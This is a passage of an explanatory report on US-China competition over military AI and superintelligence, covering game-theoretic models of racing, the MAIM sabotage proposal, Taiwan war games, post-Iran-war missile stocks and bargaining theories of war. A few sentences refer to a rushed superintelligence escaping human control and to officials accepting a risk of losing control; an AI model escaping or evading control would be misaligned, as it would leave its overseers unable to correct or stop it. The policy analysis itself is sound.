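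Not all American officials were thinking about superintelligence either. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, the organisation behind Rodriguez's podcast, that Washington was "all-in" on military AI and on staying ahead of China, but that most people in national security still thought superintelligence sounded like science fiction. That suggests many officials who spoke of an AI race in 2025 meant military or commercial competition.

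The best-known argument for racing on safety grounds comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in June 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to slow down at the critical moment and make the technology safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack while it was falling behind, and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety, in which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest. If Scharre's estimate is right, the United States would also have only six to twelve months to do that work, without knowing exactly how close China was.

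Rendall and colleagues would prefer Washington to share what it learns about keeping AI under control. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have endangered Americans too. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because some methods that make an AI model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

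### Two games

Game theory helps show where the two sides of this debate disagree. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 each |
| Stag hunt | 4 each | 3 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 each |

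In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Trust does not help, because a government that was certain its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

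In the stag hunt, the right choice depends on what the other side is likely to do. If the other side holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is more than one half. At 60 percent, for example, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.6, while at 40 percent holding back is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4. Both sides could still race out of fear, even though neither wants to, and convincing people that a race has already begun is one way to produce that fear.

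The tables differ only in whether a country does better by racing alone or by joining in mutual restraint, which depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is. If any race in the prisoner's dilemma carried a 10 percent chance of a disaster that left both countries with nothing, racing alone would still be worth 3.6, more than the 3 from mutual restraint. Above 25 percent, it would be worth less than 3, and the game would become a stag hunt. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have warned that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. With these payoffs, some double-digit risks would look acceptable to a government that cared only about its own payoff.

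Much of the dispute is therefore about which game each competition resembles, and the answer may differ among the three. Superintelligence looks like a stag hunt to anyone who thinks a rushed version would probably escape control. Targeting software looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, since an army with a faster kill chain has an advantage whether or not its enemy has one, and a fault in the software is unlikely to destroy both countries. Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, once asked how the United States would respond if a rival handed decisions to machines that decided faster than people but less well. In both games, this pressure to race exists once the other side has started.

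Even a prisoner's dilemma does not make racing inevitable if the two countries play it repeatedly. A country that breaks a tacit truce gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) and then loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3), assuming the truce never recovers. If it values each round at more than half as much as the one before, the losses outweigh the gain. The prospect of these losses deters cheating only if the other side would notice it and there are later rounds. A country that expected superintelligence to settle the rivalry for good would have little reason to worry about later losses.

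### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes that the threat of sabotage could hold both countries back. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a state that sought dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the computers training the system, and go as far as bombing data centres. The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear superpower would attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

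In the games, MAIM lowers the value of racing alone. If sabotage cut that value from 4 to 2, it would have to succeed more than half the time for mutual restraint, valued at 3, to be the better result. The critics mostly doubt that sabotage would succeed that often.

One problem with MAIM is knowing when to act. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. A state relying on MAIM would have to act before its rival finished, based on intelligence about the progress of software. It might attack a project that was still years from posing a threat, or wait until the rival was too strong to stop. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2025 that the proposal needed changes before it would meet the conditions for deterrence.

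Sabotage might also fail. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and a country that expected them would have good reason to hide, copy and protect its work. Bombing would do more damage but would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over activity that looked harmless. But they do not rule out an attack, because President Kennedy accepted a risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do the same if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also doubtful about sabotage in their 2025 essay, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*.

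Even if the threat were credible, it could make a crisis more dangerous, since a state that feared sabotage might mistake an ordinary power failure at a data centre for the start of an attack. MAIM would also not limit most military AI, because a government is unlikely to bomb a data centre to stop its rival from improving at tasks such as recognising ships.

### Why others think a race is unavoidable

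Scharre says that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. That is a good reason not to call the competition an arms race, but those who expect a race can accept much of what he says about AI and still see in it a reason to expect restraint to fail. Neither country will give up technology that its hospitals and factories need, and the same chips and models can serve an army.

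Gains in AI are also hard to see. A satellite can photograph a new destroyer in a shipyard, but it cannot show whether one country's software for controlling drones is better than the other's. Scharre says the two sides might find out only by fighting. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worthwhile only if each country can detect the other's cheating. A country that cannot do so has to assume that the other is cheating.

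Wars elsewhere may add to the pressure for an arms race. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars let armies test AI on real enemies, and that the results push larger powers to compete. They consider arms-race dynamics "already observable". They judge the direction of this effect but not its size, and say its influence on the risk of war between great powers depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders.

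China's leaders talk about AI as an especially important technology. In 2017 the government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI would help the country gain the initiative in global technological competition, and he has since pressed the PLA to adopt it. American officials who say that China is competing hard have evidence for the claim.

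These statements fit the military and commercial competitions, and Ó hÉigeartaigh could accept all of them without changing his mind about superintelligence. But all three competitions use the same data centres. A country that builds enough of them for its factories and its army has also built much of what it would need to pursue superintelligence quickly, even if it never intended to. China could see the Pentagon's $46 billion request as building that capacity. Holding back from superintelligence would not require either country to give up Maven or its Chinese equivalents, but each would need a way to tell what the other's computers were doing.

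## What force comparisons, war games and missile stocks show

The case for hurrying AI into weapons is stronger if the United States is short of ordinary weapons near Taiwan. Analysts have tried to measure any shortage by counting forces, comparing budgets, running war games and estimating how many missiles the United States has left. China has more ships, shipbuilding capacity and land-based missiles, while the United States spends more overall and has more nuclear warheads and nuclear-powered submarines. In the best-known public war games, the United States usually stops an invasion, but it suffers heavy losses and fires thousands of long-range missiles. It fired many such missiles at Iran in 2026.

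### Ships, aircraft, missiles and warheads

Figures on Chinese forces usually come from the Pentagon's annual report to Congress. In the December 2025 edition, the Pentagon called China's build-up "historic" (Noury 2025, *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). The table combines data from that edition, the December 2024 edition and public counts of American forces.

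| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warships and submarines | more than 370 in 2024, forecast to reach 435 by 2030 | about 290 |
| Aircraft carriers | 3, forecast to reach 9 by 2035 | 11 |
| Submarines (included above) | about 60, of which 12 are nuclear-powered | about 70, all nuclear-powered |
| Nuclear warheads | low 600s at the end of 2024, forecast to pass 1,000 by 2030 | about 3,700 |

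American warships are larger on average, but China can keep almost its whole fleet near home, while the US Navy also has to cover the Middle East, Europe and the Atlantic. The carrier forecast matters less for Taiwan because Chinese aircraft can reach the island from land bases. More carriers would mainly help China in distant seas.

US submarines are nuclear-powered and can stay submerged for months. Most Chinese submarines have diesel engines and less endurance, though they need less when they operate close to their own ports. The United States will find it hard to keep its lead in submarines, because its shipyards have recently completed little more than one attack submarine a year against a goal of two.

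The 2024 edition reported that China had about 2,400 combat aircraft. The United States has more in total, but it lacks the airfields to use most of them near Taiwan.

China's clearest advantage is in land-based missiles. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had about 3,100 with less than intercontinental range. A year later the Pentagon wrote that Chinese strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China, far enough to include Guam, and that enough of them could seriously disrupt American operations. The United States has only a few ground launchers in the region and depends on aircraft, ships and submarines to carry its missiles within range.

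China's nuclear arsenal grew more slowly in 2024 than the roughly 100 warheads a year it had been adding since 2020, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The forecast of more than 1,000 warheads still looks plausible, because China could reach it by the end of 2030 if it added about 65 a year. One of the PLA's goals for 2027 is a "strategic counterbalance" against the United States in nuclear and other strategic forces. China could achieve that with fewer warheads than the United States has, as long as it was confident that some would survive an American attack.

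The widest gap is in shipbuilding. The US Office of Naval Intelligence has estimated that Chinese shipyards have more than 200 times the capacity of American ones. Most of that capacity builds merchant ships. A yard that makes bulk carriers cannot easily switch to destroyers, but it could repair damaged warships or build landing barges. China could therefore replace its losses much faster than the United States in a war of several years, though this would matter little in a war of a few weeks. The United States would also struggle to supply its forces across the Pacific. According to *The Arsenal of Democracy*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, the average ship in the government's reserve cargo fleet is over 45 years old.

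### Spending on weapons

The United States still spends far more than China on its armed forces overall. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put American military spending in 2025 at $954 billion and China's at $336 billion, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement*. Much of the US spending goes to running and maintaining existing forces.

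Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, compared only what China and the US spend on buying military equipment. It estimated that the PLA spent $158 billion in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, as CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) first reported. By its estimate, China overtook the US in 2022, when it spent about $3 billion more.

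The result depends on how the consultancy priced Chinese weapons. SIPRI converts Chinese spending into dollars at the exchange rate. Jackie Deal, the consultancy's founder, said her team estimated what the United States would have to pay for comparable systems, according to ChinaTechNews' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026). Her method generally produces a higher total because Chinese labour is cheaper. If China built a destroyer for the equivalent of $500 million and an American shipyard would charge $1 billion for a similar one, Deal's team would count it as $1 billion, twice SIPRI's figure.

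Valuing Chinese weapons at the price of comparable American ones makes sense because low wages for shipbuilders do not make a destroyer less dangerous. But the method requires judging which weapons are comparable, and treating a noisy submarine as the equal of a quiet one would overstate what China has bought. If bad procurement makes American destroyers more expensive, the method also assigns a higher value to Chinese ones, even though China has not built any more.

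China's $6 billion lead would disappear if the consultancy had priced Chinese weapons just 4 percent too high. The estimate is therefore much better evidence of rough equality in current weapons purchases than of a Chinese lead. Even rough equality is a large change from the 1990s. This change will take time to affect the military balance fully, because each year's purchases add only a little to what both countries already own.

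Michael Swaine, who favours accepting a balance of power in Asia, wrote in 2022 that "threat inflation" was a major problem in assessments of China's military. President Trump has since provided an example, writing as he urged Congress to pass his defence budget that China spends more than $4 trillion on its military, including subsidies. That is about twelve times SIPRI's estimate, and nothing in the consultancy's published findings supports a figure close to that.

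### War games of an invasion and a blockade

Spending and force totals cannot show whether China could take Taiwan. Analysts use war games to study this question, with people playing the two sides. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), a CSIS study by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, describes 24 games of a Chinese invasion in 2026, played under different assumptions. Players moved forces on a map, and rules based on past campaigns and weapons data determined the losses, with some allowance for luck. The games covered the first few weeks of the war and left out nuclear weapons.

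In most runs of the war game, China landed troops on Taiwan but could not supply enough of them to take the island, because American, Japanese and Taiwanese forces sank too many of its ships. In the main scenario, the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and hundreds of aircraft, most of them destroyed on the ground, and suffered thousands of casualties. China lost much of its navy.

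The designers identified four conditions for stopping the invasion:

- Taiwan's army has to fight, and hold the landing force near the beaches.
- Taiwan needs its weapons before the war starts, because nobody could resupply it as Ukraine's neighbours have resupplied Ukraine.
- The United States must be able to fight from its bases in Japan.
- US forces need enough long-range missiles to sink Chinese ships without coming close to China's air defences.

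China won when Taiwan fought alone, and also in a scenario that combined several assumptions unfavourable to the United States, including a neutral Japan.

The last condition made missile stocks very important. *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (2023), another CSIS study, by Seth Jones, reported that US forces in the games typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks. About 4,000 of these were JASSMs, cruise missiles that aircraft launch at targets on land. About 450 were LRASMs, a version designed to hit ships, and US forces ran out of them within the first week. The games' designers assumed in their main scenario that ordinary JASSMs could hit ships too. If JASSMs cannot, the United States would have far fewer weapons for sinking an invasion fleet.

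*Lights Out?* (2025), by the same three designers, used 26 games to study a blockade. The designers fixed in advance how much force each side could use in 21 games and let the players decide in the other five. Energy was Taiwan's main weakness. Its natural gas would last about ten days, its coal about seven weeks and its oil about 20 weeks. Taiwan could resist a blockade by Chinese coastguard ships for some time, but generally needed American help once China used submarines, mines and missiles. The designers found that a blockade could easily grow into a larger war, and rejected the idea that it would be a low-risk alternative to an invasion, with few losses.

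These results are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's remark that "we lose every time" in the Pentagon's war games. *The Arsenal of Democracy* concludes from the best public games that the United States would probably win a large war today, with significant losses. Both statements could be accurate. Officers often design classified games to expose weaknesses, so they may choose a scenario near the worst case. They also have secret data on weapons. A player who loses two carriers may also call the game a defeat even if Taiwan survives.

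### Why the games cannot give odds

The designers chose which assumptions to test and how often, so if China had won six of the 24 runs, that would not mean a real invasion had a 25 percent chance of success. Adding ten runs with a neutral Japan would have increased the number of Chinese victories without changing China's actual chances.

Estimating the odds of a US victory from war games also requires knowing how likely each assumption is. A war game cannot show, for example, whether a Japanese prime minister would let the United States use bases in Japan. Suppose the United States won 90 percent of games when it could use those bases and 20 percent when it could not. Its overall chance of winning would be 83 percent if Japan were 90 percent likely to agree, but 55 percent if Japan were only 50 percent likely to agree.

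The runs also share rules, so they are not independent. If the designers overestimated how well missiles find ships at sea, every run that used that rule would be wrong in the same direction. The PLA's weaknesses in joint operations, submarine hunting and command could make a real invasion go worse for China than the rules implied. US forces could also do worse than expected if China cut their communications.

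The games are much better evidence about which conditions matter than about how likely the United States is to win. An American victory depended on Japanese bases and long-range missiles in so many runs that losing either would be serious, whatever the true odds. Both CSIS studies predate the Iran war, which reduced the supply of missiles.

### What the Iran war used up

American missile stocks are secret. In CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, published in April 2026, Mark Cancian and Chris Park estimated them from budget documents. They added up 20 years of deliveries, then subtracted 5 percent for training and testing and the missiles that US forces had fired or given away before the Iran war. Newsroom America's *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) relays the Patriot and THAAD estimates below, and Altman's *Severity Of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons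 Stockpiles Detailed In New Report* (2026) gives the other totals. The last column shows when, as of May, Cancian and Park expected stocks to recover (*Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*).

| Missile | Purpose | Stock before the war | Used in the 39-day campaign | Back to pre-war level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | intercepting missiles and aircraft | about 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 (45–61%) | 2029 or later |
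| THAAD | intercepting ballistic missiles at high altitude | about 360 | 190–290 (53–81%) | end of 2029 |
| SM-3 | intercepting ballistic missiles from ships | about 400 | up to about 250 | early 2029 |
| SM-6 | intercepting aircraft and missiles from ships | about 1,250 | 190–370 (15–30%) | early 2029 |
| Tomahawk | striking land targets from ships and submarines | about 3,100 | over 1,000 (a third) | late 2030 |
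| JASSM | striking land targets from aircraft | over 4,000 | over 1,100 (about a quarter) | within about a year |

Fighting resumed in the summer. By late July, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), Cancian and Park estimated that the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors and 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors left. On their earlier figures, as few as 70 THAAD interceptors might have been left in April, but they had since raised their estimate of the pre-war stock from about 360 to 452. A revision that large shows how uncertain these estimates are, especially for a missile held in small numbers.

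By 10 November, US forces had used about two-thirds of their pre-war Patriots, half of their THAAD interceptors, and a third each of their Tomahawks and JASSMs, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026). In an update published that day in *Munition Inventories*, Cancian and Park (2026) concluded that the United States had enough munitions to fight Iran again, but that there was "great concern" about a war with China.

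US forces are mainly short of long-range missiles. They still have plenty of guided bombs, but they may have to fall back on weapons that reach less than 300 miles, as Fletcher (2026) explains in *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows*. A bomb with a JDAM guidance kit costs under $100,000 and carries the same 1,000-pound payload as a $2.6 million JASSM, but the aircraft dropping it has to fly close to the target. US pilots could do that over Iran once they had destroyed its air defences. Destroying China's would take much longer, if it were possible at all.

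In the 2023 invasion games, US forces fired about 190 JASSMs a day. At that rate, the roughly 2,900 left after the 39-day campaign would have lasted about 15 days, compared with 21 days for the 4,000 that players typically used. *The Arsenal of Democracy* puts the total at fewer than 3,000, based on other public estimates, so the supply may have been smaller even before the war.

China would probably fire its land-based missiles at the bases and ships from which US forces would defend Taiwan, so the supply of interceptors matters. Crews commonly fire two Patriots at each incoming missile. At that rate, the pre-war stock could have engaged about 1,165 missiles, and the 800 or so Patriots left in July could have engaged about 400. China has around 3,100 land-based missiles. It would not fire all of them at American bases, and other interceptors would help, but the United States could not send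 every Patriot to Asia. The United States was therefore short of interceptors for a war with China before it fired any at Iran, as *Last Rounds?* also concluded.

### How long replacement takes

Lockheed Martin makes about 650 of the newest Patriot missiles a year, and half, about 325, go to US forces. At that rate, replacing 1,060 missiles would take 3.3 years and replacing 1,430 would take 4.4. Replacing the two-thirds used by November, about 1,550 missiles, would take 4.8 years.

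If the United States kept the whole output, it could replace the losses from the 39 days in 1.6 to 2.2 years, but that would leave none for Ukraine, which needs them against Russian missiles, or for allies such as Japan that would help in a war over Taiwan. Lockheed plans to make 2,000 a year by 2030. Half of that output would replace the same losses in 13 to 17 months, but only once the company has expanded its factories.

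Even the estimate of 3.3 to 4.4 years assumes that the Pentagon has already ordered enough missiles to take its half. It bought an average of only 225 Patriots a year over the past decade, so full replacement depends on the 3,203 it has requested for 2027. Cancian and Park do not expect those to start arriving until May 2029. *Last Rounds?* put the time from the vote in Congress to the last delivery at about 52 months. Signing a contract takes months, making the first missile can take three years, and delivering the rest takes about another year.

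Money may still limit missile purchases, although Cancian and Park think the remaining problem is time, because both parties in Congress support buying more missiles. Their July paper, *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, reports that the Trump administration wants $95 billion for munitions in the 2027 budget and another $21 billion in a separate request to pay for the war. Most of the missile money for 2027 is in the $350 billion package that Congress has yet to approve. CNAS's *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget* calls even the full request necessary but insufficient to close the gap.

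### The years before stocks recover

The shortage has already affected Asia. The Pentagon moved weapons from stores in Asia and Europe to the Middle East, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). Japan's order of 400 Tomahawks may arrive late. In May the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, told senators that the United States was pausing arms sales to Taiwan to make sure it had enough munitions for the Iran war. In the 2023 games Taiwan had to have its weapons before the fighting began, so a long pause could do harm out of proportion to the number of missiles involved.

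The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, told Altman in May that the military had everything it needed and "a deep arsenal of capabilities". Hegseth, however, has acknowledged that some stocks would take months to replace and others years.

*Out of Ammo* (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that no reform could produce enough submarines, fighters and advanced missiles to defeat an attack on Taiwan within two years. It urges the Pentagon to buy large numbers of cheap drones and sensors instead. One candidate is LUCAS, an American copy of an Iranian attack drone. It costs $35,000 and can fly about 500 miles, but carries only a 40-pound warhead. Matching the payload of one JASSM missile would take 25 drones. They would cost $875,000, a third of the missile's price, but their smaller explosions might not sink a ship that a JASSM would.

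Cancian and Park also see a reason China might hold back. US forces have shown great skill against Iran, Venezuela and the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group that attacked shipping in the Red Sea. China's leaders know that their own forces lack such experience. Cancian and Park think this difference "may preserve deterrence until munitions inventories are restored".

That is plausible, since US intelligence agencies think Chinese officials already see a high risk of failure in an invasion. But the wars that gave American crews their experience also used up missiles, and Chinese planners can read public estimates of how many are left. Even skilled crews, who can waste fewer interceptors, cannot stop a large missile attack once they run out.

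### Dividing the causes

China's own buildup accounts for most of the change in ships, warheads and land-based missiles. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025) reported that China had added warheads, introduced new amphibious assault ships and stealth fighters, and expanded its use of drones, while purging senior officers. Better US procurement could not have stopped this buildup, but it could have provided more of the weapons needed to counter it.

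The missile shortage has more to do with small American orders. US forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks and more than 1,000 JASSMs at Iran, and the Pentagon buys both through the same system. The Air Force had ordered nearly 500 JASSMs a year for a decade, so enough are on the way to restore the stock within about a year. Tomahawk orders had averaged only 86 a year, so the war used up almost twelve years' worth, and the stock will not recover until late 2030.

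*Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* (Cancian and Park, CSIS, July 2026) explains why the orders were so small. After the Cold War the Pentagon planned for short wars against countries such as Iraq and North Korea, which would need fewer missiles than a war with the Soviet Union. In 1993 it told defence companies to merge or find other business. The number of large prime contractors fell from 51 to five, and those that remained kept little spare capacity. Missiles also do badly in budget disputes because they stay in bunkers unless there is a war, whereas a ship is in public view throughout its 30 years of service.

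This supports Flournoy's complaint that the Pentagon spends too little on long-range missiles. It gives much less support to the complaint that new weapons take too long to develop, because the 12-year average delay is largely irrelevant to a missile the Navy has had since the 1980s.

Slow acquisition matters more for newer weapons. The Army got approval for full production of the Precision Strike Missile, which it fires from trucks, only in July 2025. It had fewer than 100 when the Iran war began and used between 40 and 70 of them in the 39-day campaign. Slow acquisition also explains, at least in part, the missing Replicator drones.

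*The Arsenal of Democracy* puts most of the blame on manufacturing. On this view, American technology is still good, but industry cannot produce it in large enough numbers. Only a handful of companies make rocket motors, for example, and suppliers will not pay for new factories unless they expect steady orders. Years of small orders left the companies unable to make much, so it is hard to separate weak demand from weak industry as causes.

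Recent wars then used up stocks that were already too small. Before 2026 the United States had fired about 150 THAAD interceptors in the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, and at least 135 Tomahawks at the Houthis. Trump administration officials have also blamed aid to Ukraine for the shortage. But of the 102 kinds of equipment sent to Ukraine, US forces have used only four in the air war against Iran. The main one is the Patriot missile. Ukraine received about 600, though some came from new production or European countries and so did not reduce American stocks.

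Even for Patriots, the Iran war explains only part of the shortage. In 2025 the Army raised its planned total purchases of the newest model from 3,376 to 13,773. By November 2026 the war had used about 1,550 Patriots of all models, equal to 15 percent of that increase. The Army's target covers many years of purchases, so it is not an estimate of what a war with China would require, but the increase shows that the Army already considered its earlier plans far too small.

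The stock of Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs) is the clearest evidence that the US missile shortage predates the Iran war. US forces have fired few or none of them at Iran, yet *The Arsenal of Democracy* estimates that the United States has only about 400, slightly fewer than players in the 2023 war games used up within a week.

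## Whether a shifting balance or an arms build-up makes war more likely

If the Pentagon's orders arrive on time, the United States will by about 2030 have replaced most of the missiles it fired at Iran. That might discourage China from attacking Taiwan, or it might persuade Chinese leaders to attack before the missiles arrive. Officials in both countries call the other side's weapons "destabilising", which can mean that a weapon changes who would win a war, provokes the other side into building more, or gives a government a reason to start fighting. These effects do not always occur together. The atomic bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 transformed the military balance and sped up the nuclear arms race, but it did not lead to a war between the superpowers.

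### War as a failed bargain

The best-known account of how a shift in power can lead to war is in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon starts with the puzzle of why wars happen at all. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should always be a deal that both would prefer.

In his simplest example, two people have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. States face a similar choice over territory or influence. If one state would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost it *a* and its rival *b*, both prefer peace whenever the first state's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This range widens as the costs of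 war rise.

This assumes that the two sides can divide what they are disputing and that their leaders do not enjoy gambling with it. Fearon thinks both assumptions are usually reasonable, so he looks for other reasons why governments fail to reach a deal.

Rivals can fail to reach a compromise that would avoid war because each knows things about its own forces that it cannot safely reveal. In 1903 Russia refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had revealed its war plans, they would have been less likely to work. Military AI may create the same problem, because a government that proved how well its targeting software worked would help its rival find ways to defeat that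 software.

The other reason is a *commitment problem*. A deal may suit both sides today but give one of them a reason to break it later, and no court can force a government to keep it.

### Why a coming shift in power can defeat any deal

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, and a war would reduce each one's payoff by 0.1. Both give the future a weight of 0.9 and the present a weight of 0.1. One state would win a war today with probability 0.6, so fighting now is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to it.

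Now suppose the state's chance of winning is about to fall to 0.3. War would then be worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and its rival would have no reason to offer it more. The most it can get from peace is everything today and 0.2 afterwards, or 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. That is less than the 0.5 it expects from fighting now, so it fights. If its chance were about to fall only to 0.55, it could get up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505 from peace, so it would wait. The break-even point is a later chance of winning of about 0.544.

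Both states would be better off if the weakening one permanently kept a share of 0.55. Its rival might gladly promise that, but once stronger, it could threaten war and cut the share to 0.2. The weakening state therefore fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack.

The example assumes that the rival can hand over everything today, and that after the shift the weakening state gets only what it could have got by fighting. It also assumes that both sides know how far the balance will move, and when.

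A rapid shift in power is more likely to lead to war than a gradual one. If the same fall from 0.6 to 0.3 came in six equal steps, with a new bargain at each, the weakening state would never have a reason to fight, because its rival could always offer enough now to make up for the next small loss. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in power are the common cause of several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately.

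Making war more costly helps only a little unless the increase is large. If war cost each side 0.2, the break-even point would move only from 0.544 to 0.533, because the stronger rival could later use the higher cost to demand more. But once war cost the weakening state 0.5, fighting would be worth at most 0.1 to it, and it could get that much from peace however weak it was about to become.

The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, which would be an extreme case of a rapid shift in power. If a state's chance of winning a war were about to fall to zero, peace would be worth at most 0.1 to it. It would fight even with only a 25 percent chance of winning today, because fighting would be worth 0.15 (0.25 minus a war cost of 0.1). It would also have to believe that its rival was about to develop superintelligence.

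Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed on heads. This is a good reason not to use Fearon's model to predict the year of an invasion, but the model can still show which changes would make an invasion more likely.

### Two windows over Taiwan

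If the US lags behind China militarily for long, Beijing could be tempted to attack Taiwan. Powell calls a state "dissatisfied" if it expects more from war than it gets from the status quo, and the better China's odds of taking Taiwan, the more likely China is to be dissatisfied. In the simple bargaining model, the other side then makes concessions, because it would lose more by fighting.

Concessions over Taiwan would be hard to make because the island is itself a source of military power. In Fearon's example, Finland refused in 1939 to give Stalin some tiny islands that he seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. The Finns believed he would use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. A Chinese foothold on Taiwan would be worth far more than those islands because Taiwan sits in the middle of the first island chain. Beijing could promise the Taiwanese autonomy in return for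 unification, but its crackdown in Hong Kong since 2020 has made such promises hard to believe.

But if Beijing expected the lag to continue, it would also have a reason to wait, because an invasion would be easier later. It has most reason to hurry if it thinks the lag is about to end, and Hegseth's drone plans and Admiral Paparo's talk of exceeding China's build-up give it grounds to think so. China would then be the state in the worked example whose chances are about to fall.

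This window may be less dangerous than it looks from the numbers. The Pentagon rarely makes sudden changes, and its missiles will arrive in batches over several years, which is closer to six small steps than to one large one. A stronger United States also might not demand anything new of China, unlike the rival in the example, which takes all it can get. If Washington continued to withhold support for Taiwanese independence, Beijing would mainly lose the chance of an easier invasion. Waiting would look much worse to Beijing if it came to expect American support for independence.

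The example is too optimistic in another way. No one will give Beijing everything it wants today to make up for its being weaker tomorrow, so peace may be worth less to China than calculated.

Much therefore depends on whether Chinese leaders think time is on their side, and their public statements are mixed. Xi said in January 2021 that time and momentum were with China, but he has also said that the Taiwan question cannot pass from one generation to the next. He has reasons to wait, since China's fleet and nuclear arsenal are growing and he needs to rebuild his high command after the purges, but China's ageing population and American rearmament are reasons to act sooner.

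If US officials are right that Beijing is waiting for Taiwan's 2028 election, then Beijing does not feel it must act at once. But US stocks of several important missiles would still be low if the election result disappointed Beijing.

### Deterrence and spirals

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two models that lead to opposite conclusions about building up forces. In the *deterrence model*, wars begin when an aggressor doubts its opponent's strength or will, so the opponent should arm and stand firm. In the *spiral model*, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each takes the other's weapons as a sign of hostility and arms in response, so standing firm makes each side more afraid. Supporters of the deterrence model usually cite the appeasement of Hitler, and supporters of the spiral model usually cite the years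 before the First World War.

Flournoy's argument for faster procurement follows the deterrence model. In *Embrace the Arms Race in Asia*, Spencer-Churchill (2021) argues for accepting such a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear that talk of a race could create one is a version of the spiral model.

The models differ mainly in their assumptions about what the other side wants, and better information about this can make war more likely. Powell notes that British leaders became more willing to fight in 1939 as they learned more about Hitler's aims, because they concluded that no concession they could accept would satisfy him.

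Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that the likelihood of a spiral depends heavily on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that defence has the advantage and a state needs to spend only 50 cents to offset each extra dollar of its rival's forces. If one side adds $10 billion, the other replies with $5 billion, the first adds another $2.5 billion, and the race levels off after they have spent about $20 billion between them. If attack has the advantage and offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, the replies grow from $15 billion to $22.5 billion and beyond, and the race stops only when one side can no longer afford it.

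A spiral is also less likely if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Before 1914 Britain needed a large navy to protect its imports, but any navy able to do that could also threaten German trade and colonies.

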